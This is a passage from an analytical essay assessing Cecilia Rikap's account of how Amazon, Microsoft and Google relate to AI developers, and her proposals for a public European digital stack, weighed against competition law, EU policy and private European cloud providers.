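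Rikap's evidence on who sets the research agenda is weaker. Google had nine of the 39 members of the organising committee of NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, and in 2022 it had more papers accepted there than anyone else. Rikap writes that companies on such committees "get to define" which papers succeed. But nine members can't outvote the other 30, and Google may have had the most papers because it employed the most researchers. She also cites work by Joel Klinger and colleagues, who found that companies were drawing the whole field towards methods that need vast amounts of data and computing. That would suit firms that rent out computing, but the methods also worked, which gave researchers a good reason to adopt them.

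The companies give away open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, and earn money from related products and services. Rikap's main example is Google's Android, which many phone makers adopted because it was free. Google persuaded them to pre-install its app store, Google Play. Developers then wrote apps for Android at their own risk, and Google takes a fee on their sales.

Outsiders also improve the big companies' code. In 2018, 41 per cent of the contributors to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, did not work for Google. For a similar project at Facebook (now Meta), the figure was 83 per cent. Meta wanted the same kind of help with Llama, its downloadable model family, which it ran on other companies' clouds. As Rikap described it in 2024, Llama's licence required any company with more than 700 million active users to ask Meta for separate permission, and Meta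 kept the training data to itself. Rikap concludes that the big companies have co-opted the open-source community. Android supports her conclusion, because its app shop is hard to avoid. TensorFlow is weaker evidence, since the volunteers and their employers can also use the improved software, on any machine.

### Is "satellite" the right word?

OpenAI no longer fits the term "satellite", because it is not tied to a single company. Apart from its dealings with Microsoft and Amazon, it has its Stargate data-centre project and an agreement to use six gigawatts' worth of chips from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. When the April 2026 terms with Microsoft came out, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Holland Dresser, wrote that its products would be available "across all clouds", as w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms* reported.

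Microsoft's income from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In the following quarter it was about $10 billion, nearly 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026). During the same period, Microsoft gave up much of its say over where OpenAI could buy and sell. Rent and control don't always rise together, though Rikap's account tends to treat them as one thing.

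Microsoft and OpenAI depend on each other. About 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion. As a supplier, Microsoft can threaten OpenAI, but carrying out those threats would badly hurt Microsoft too.

Anthropic fits the word even less well under company law, because neither Amazon nor Google can vote its management out. Both held non-voting shares, according to press reports that FTC staff cited in January 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company's stock market filing of October 2026 leaves the founders in charge through a special class of share. If enough of them leave, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust takes over.

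Rikap could reply that Anthropic's founders, whatever votes they hold, can run the company as they like only while somebody supplies the computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If demand fell, Anthropic would have to ask its suppliers for easier terms, and they could want something in return. OpenAI also still needs cloud providers, even though it can choose among them.

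That reply establishes dependence, which is different from control. A household depends on its electricity company, but the company has no say in what the household cooks. Judging how dependent a developer is would require knowing how long it would take to replace its supplier and how much that would cost. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, and it was apparently still moving 17 months later, which gives some idea of the time involved.

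To show control, a researcher would need cases in which a cloud company and an AI developer wanted different things and the developer gave way. For example, a cloud company might have made a start-up drop a line of research, delay a model or turn down a customer by threatening to withhold computing or raise its price. Contract clauses that restrict such decisions in advance would also count, and OpenAI's early terms with Microsoft included some. Minutes and emails from the two companies' renegotiations in 2025 and 2026 would be especially useful because they would show what each company requested, threatened and conceded.

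## What public alternatives does she propose, and could they work?

Even if the three companies don't fully control AI developers, governments have their own reasons to worry about depending on these companies, as Rikap and Marx discussed on Tech Won't Save Us in August 2025. Of the cases they discussed, Microsoft's admission to the French Senate matters most for her proposals because it concerned servers in Europe. Storing data in Europe doesn't put it beyond the US government's reach if an American company runs the servers. The US sanctions on Brazilian and international judges show that the US government will put pressure on foreign courts, although sanctioning a judge is different from cutting off a court's software. In *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty*, Rikap (2025) writes that Microsoft also closed the International Criminal Court's account at the US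 government's request, which completely paralysed the court's work. She cites only one article, from The Dissident News, which is thin support for so serious a claim.

Labour removed the British competition chair without any foreign power's involvement, which suggests that a government may choose not to confront the companies even when it could. This supports Rikap's demand that no single government control the public institutions she wants to create.

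### A public digital stack

*Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, the 2024 paper by Rikap, Marx and colleagues, proposes a public "digital stack". A stack is all the layers behind a digital service, from undersea cables and data centres to the software people use.

Public data centres would be at the bottom, renting out storage and processing power much as Amazon does now. Non-profit international consortia would run them. The authors would like a United Nations agency to organise the work, modelled on the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates mail between countries. They accept that regional groups may have to start without it.

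The layer above the data centres would be "universal platforms", such as search engines and foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other products are built. Under the proposal, these platforms would be a commons, a shared resource open to everyone under common rules. New public institutions, with seats for states and civil society, would govern them. Some platforms could be smaller, such as local online marketplaces for goods and national systems for sharing hospital data.

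The top layer is a public marketplace where companies and volunteers could offer their own software, free or paid. Rikap thinks governments tend to forget this part. The EU's "AI factories", which are publicly funded computing centres, could replace the machines that start-ups rent, but not the marketplace where they sell their products. A hospital can now find thousands of software products on Amazon's cloud under one set of rules, while a public data centre without a marketplace would offer it only computing power.

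A new cloud marketplace struggles to attract software companies without customers, or customers without software. To solve this, the authors propose that governments buy from the public marketplace and end their contracts with the big technology companies as soon as the law allows. Rikap goes further in the 2025 roadmap, proposing that all public purchasing of digital products go through the public stack. This would guarantee demand, but ministries would still be locked in to a supplier, now the public one, and unable to go elsewhere if its service was slow or unreliable.

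Part of the money would come from taxes on large digital companies. The authors want each country, or each continent where possible, to tax the companies' total revenues there, because profits are easy to move to low-tax countries. They also want a tax on the money companies make from data they collect for free. This tax would take into account how many people are online and for how long.

### The research institution and its data

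In the Common Wealth report, Rikap proposes an international public research institution to build the public models, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to show the scale required. The model's technical report listed 276 employees as authors, and Microsoft staff and outside testers also helped. Rikap concludes that no start-up or university could do such work alone.

The institution would have to win researchers back from the technology companies. She thinks that would take a clear purpose, enough processing power, access to public data, adequate pay, and hundreds of experienced colleagues instead of one professor with a few students. She grants that adequate pay might require raising academic salaries across the board. Her 2025 roadmap uses CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one example to follow, but adds social scientists who would help decide which AI models to build.

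Rikap proposes obtaining public data through "data solidarity", a principle she takes from the health policy scholars Ilona Kickbusch and Barbara Prainsack. People and countries would agree to share data for public research, under public rules, and the results would stay public. Companies with public contracts would have to share what they collect. For example, a bicycle-hire firm would give the city data on popular routes to show where to build cycle lanes. Nobody would record who rode where.

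Health records are a harder case. Rikap wants to pool them in anonymised form and, in the 2025 roadmap, to combine them with social and environmental data. That could show, for instance, whether asthma is more common near traffic or in bad housing. But each added detail makes it easier to identify the patient, even with the name removed. Her safeguards are informed permission, an easy way to opt out and a ban on any use except public research and policy. These limit who may look at the data but don't remove the risk of identification.

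### Why she doesn't rely on competition law

A regulator could instead break up the big companies or help rivals challenge them. Rikap and her co-authors favour this in some markets, and would undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. But they object that parts of the stack are natural monopolies, in which one supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than several.

Suppose a search engine costs a fixed €1 billion a year to run, plus €1 per user (these figures are invented). One company serving 100 million people would spend €11 per user, while two companies with 50 million each would spend €21. The authors add that search engines improve with use, so splitting the users could also make the results worse. Rikap also doubts that break-ups would separate the companies in practice. She writes that the Chinese firms Alibaba and Ant Group are legally separate but still combine their data.

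The paper offers three remedies for a natural monopoly. A government could regulate the company as a utility, make it license its algorithms to others, as IBM once had to do, or create a public alternative, which is the paper's preferred option. But the paper's own argument counts against that option. Rikap concedes that the public stack "will not fully replace Big Tech". A public search engine would then compete with Google in a market where two suppliers cost more than one, and it would probably be the smaller of the two. Regulating Google as a utility would avoid paying the fixed costs twice.

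The natural-monopoly argument is plausible for search, where Google has dominated for decades, but weaker for foundation models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others compete to sell.

Rules would still be necessary alongside a public alternative. The authors want large digital companies to disclose their agreements with other organisations, which would help establish how much control cloud companies have over start-ups. They would also give states a "golden share" in the most important digital companies, which can outvote all other shares in certain circumstances.

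The paper is inconsistent on corporate venture capital. Its summary recommends a ban on investments that expand a few companies' control, but its section on competition recommends only scrutiny. A strict ban might have prevented Amazon from ever investing in Anthropic, while a regulator scrutinizing the deal could have allowed the investment and removed the clauses that restricted Anthropic's choices.

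The paper would also ban some technologies, including those that replace workers without offering them meaningful alternatives and those that extend surveillance of workers. It would prohibit AI in surveillance, weapons, immigration processing, the management of workers and decisions about who gets welfare benefits. The authors don't define a "meaningful alternative", and a ban on AI in managing workers could cover software that only draws up a hospital's shifts. Elsewhere they propose a much narrower rule, forbidding only management tools that violate workers' fundamental rights. They put the paper together in less than two months from contributions by more than 40 people and organisations, and call it "a departure point".

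### Cost and technical quality

The roadmap gives no total cost, but Rikap admits in it that the cost would be substantial and says this is why countries should share it. For a sense of scale, Kapoor (2026), in *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, puts expected European investment in supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. OpenAI's October 2025 promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services was roughly 20 times as large.

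Digital taxes would help, but Rikap's own example is discouraging. The province of Buenos Aires raised $14.5 million from its tax on digital services between 2021 and 2024. Google was spending about £600 million on each data centre in 2022, according to her Common Wealth report, so four years of the tax would have paid for about 2 per cent of one. A higher tax across Europe could raise far more. If taxable revenue were a hypothetical €200 billion, a 3 per cent tax would raise €6 billion a year. That income would shrink if the public stack took customers from the companies that pay the tax.

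Moving to the new system would cost money too. Hale (2026), in *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions*, reported that a technology lobbying group considers the European Commission's cost estimates for leaving American clouds far too low. The group has an interest in a high estimate, while the Commission has an interest in a low one because it wants to reduce Europe's dependence on those clouds.

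Public ownership would not make data centres use less electricity either. Kapoor describes a planned German data centre that will use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ around 120 people. Rikap would use less AI, limiting it to socially necessary tasks for which no less harmful method exists, and have countries share facilities instead of each building its own. That would reduce electricity use. It also means that she isn't trying to match everything the three companies offer.

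She acknowledges that Europe has little chance in the short or medium term of catching up with Nvidia in designing chips or with the Taiwanese company TSMC in making them, so she suggests that European institutions buy chips together. Joint buying might get them a better price, but it wouldn't help if Washington stopped Nvidia from selling to them, so the public stack would be as exposed to that risk as the private one.

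The most practical change in the 2025 roadmap is to let the stack begin with a single sector, such as health or education, and a model made for it. Schools and hospitals can do a lot with models that are a year or two behind the newest ones. Governments could also see whether a public body can competently run a small system before they commit everything to it.

States have managed comparable projects. Rikap points to ANTEL, Uruguay's state telecoms company, which has brought fibre-optic internet to nearly all of the country's connected households. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is moving to open-source software, and Copenhagen and Aarhus have moved away from Microsoft Office. Replacing a cloud is much harder than replacing office programs, but Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) reports that some European organisations already run their own arrangements for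 more independent cloud services.

Rikap warns that big companies absorb isolated public services. Her example is Pix, an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank built and the public widely adopted. Google later integrated Pix into Google Wallet, which she takes as proof. But the central bank still manages Pix, and a public service that even Google has to connect to could equally count as a success.

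### International agreement and state surveillance

Sharing the cost requires governments to agree, and European governments have struggled to agree on much smaller questions. Bômont (2025), in *Technical is political*, describes how a common security certificate for cloud services has divided EU countries. A jointly owned cloud would raise the same disputes about security and foreign suppliers, and new ones about who pays and where to put the data centres.

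The authors reply that a coalition of willing countries could start first. But they also call their proposals "an interrelated plan, not a menu", because a public payment or identity system built alone would run on an American cloud. If that is right, starting small achieves little until the data centres exist. The single-sector version comes closest to solving this problem because it would include every layer on a small scale.

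A public stack could also give the state the kind of access to personal data that Rikap fears corporations having, since one system might hold a population's health records, payments and searches. She proposes an autonomous governing body made up of trade unions, civil society groups, contributing governments and elected representatives of the research agency. Its members would leave at different times, so that no government could replace them all at once. She also wants an enforceable international agreement against using digital technology for surveillance, targeting and extermination.

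These safeguards would make quiet abuse harder. But the servers would still be in some country, whose police could arrive with a court order. This is another form of the problem Microsoft described to the French senators. Encrypting the data with keys that the operator doesn't hold would protect stored files more directly, but it is harder to combine with pooled research data, and the proposal doesn't include it.

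### The lesson of Gaia-X

Europe has already tried to build an alternative called Gaia-X, a "federated" data infrastructure that links many separate providers through common rules instead of creating a single large cloud. Rikap considers the design a failure because using such a system takes more skill than renting everything from Amazon, and small businesses in particular will choose convenience. In her Common Wealth report, she adds that the EU eventually brought in big American technology companies to develop a cloud based on Gaia-X.

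Her explanation is plausible, but she gives no data on how many organisations used Gaia-X or why others stayed away. A project can also fail because its members want different things, and a public stack with dozens of governments, unions and civil society groups on its boards would run that risk too. Her design does add guaranteed customers and one place to buy.

### What the EU is doing instead

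The European Commission shares Rikap's diagnosis of dependence, but its 2026 plans for technological sovereignty propose a different remedy. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, the Commission is concentrating on industrial uses of AI instead of developing highly capable European models. She writes that the cloud measures, still plans when she wrote in early November, do not rule out American companies, and she finds the commitments on open-source software too loose. Jacobin's *Tech Companies Can’t Build Public Digital Sovereignty* (2026) objects that the EU wants public control but expects private companies to build the systems, which may leave public institutions with little autonomy.

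In *EU*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 criticises the proposed cloud law on grounds close to Rikap's. The group says the law would mainly expand data centres, where Europe already competes fairly well, and would neglect the software that ties customers to American providers.

The EU's action under its Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers" that other businesses must go through to reach customers, is closer to her view of how the companies hold power. The Commission opened an inquiry into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in November 2025 and reached a preliminary finding against both the following June, although neither met the act's numerical thresholds. 钛媒体's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查* reported that the Commission relied instead on lock-in, high switching costs and the companies' AI tools, which had become decisive when businesses chose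 a cloud. Rikap had been arguing that market share alone doesn't capture this kind of power, and the Commission, which had access to the companies' evidence, partly agreed.

The final decision took longer than planned. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, that a draft was ready. The Commission designated AWS and Azure on 8 December 2026 and gave the companies six months to comply, according to 新浪网's *欧盟将亚马逊和微软的云服务列为“守门人”规则监管对象* (2026). Google's cloud is not included. The designation may make it easier for customers to leave, but it doesn't create a public service for them to move to or address investments in start-ups.

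### The case for private European providers

Governments could also buy from European cloud companies, which already have data centres, engineers and paying customers. A ministry could move some of its work to them years before an international consortium opened its first building. These companies need the business. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) puts their combined share of the European market at only about 13 per cent. berthub.eu's *But how to get to that European cloud?* argues that companies won't buy unproven services just because they are European, and calls for an industrial policy in which governments and industry improve the services together.

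Rikap argues that a successful European giant would behave like an American one. If parts of the stack are natural monopolies, they will concentrate power in one company whatever its nationality. ARTICLE 19 shares her worry about European competitors. Open Markets Institute's *Taming the Hyperscalers* argues that support for local clouds will fail unless governments also act against the dominant companies.

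How much Rikap's objection matters depends on what a government fears. A European company with no American parent or operations would be much harder for Washington to command, even if it charged high rents. Clingendael finds that the "sovereign clouds" sold by American companies don't solve the problems of confidentiality and continuity. A private European provider could therefore be a real improvement for a court worried about sanctions, and could be available sooner than a public stack. It would do much less for a health service worried about paying rent for decades on software it can never inspect.
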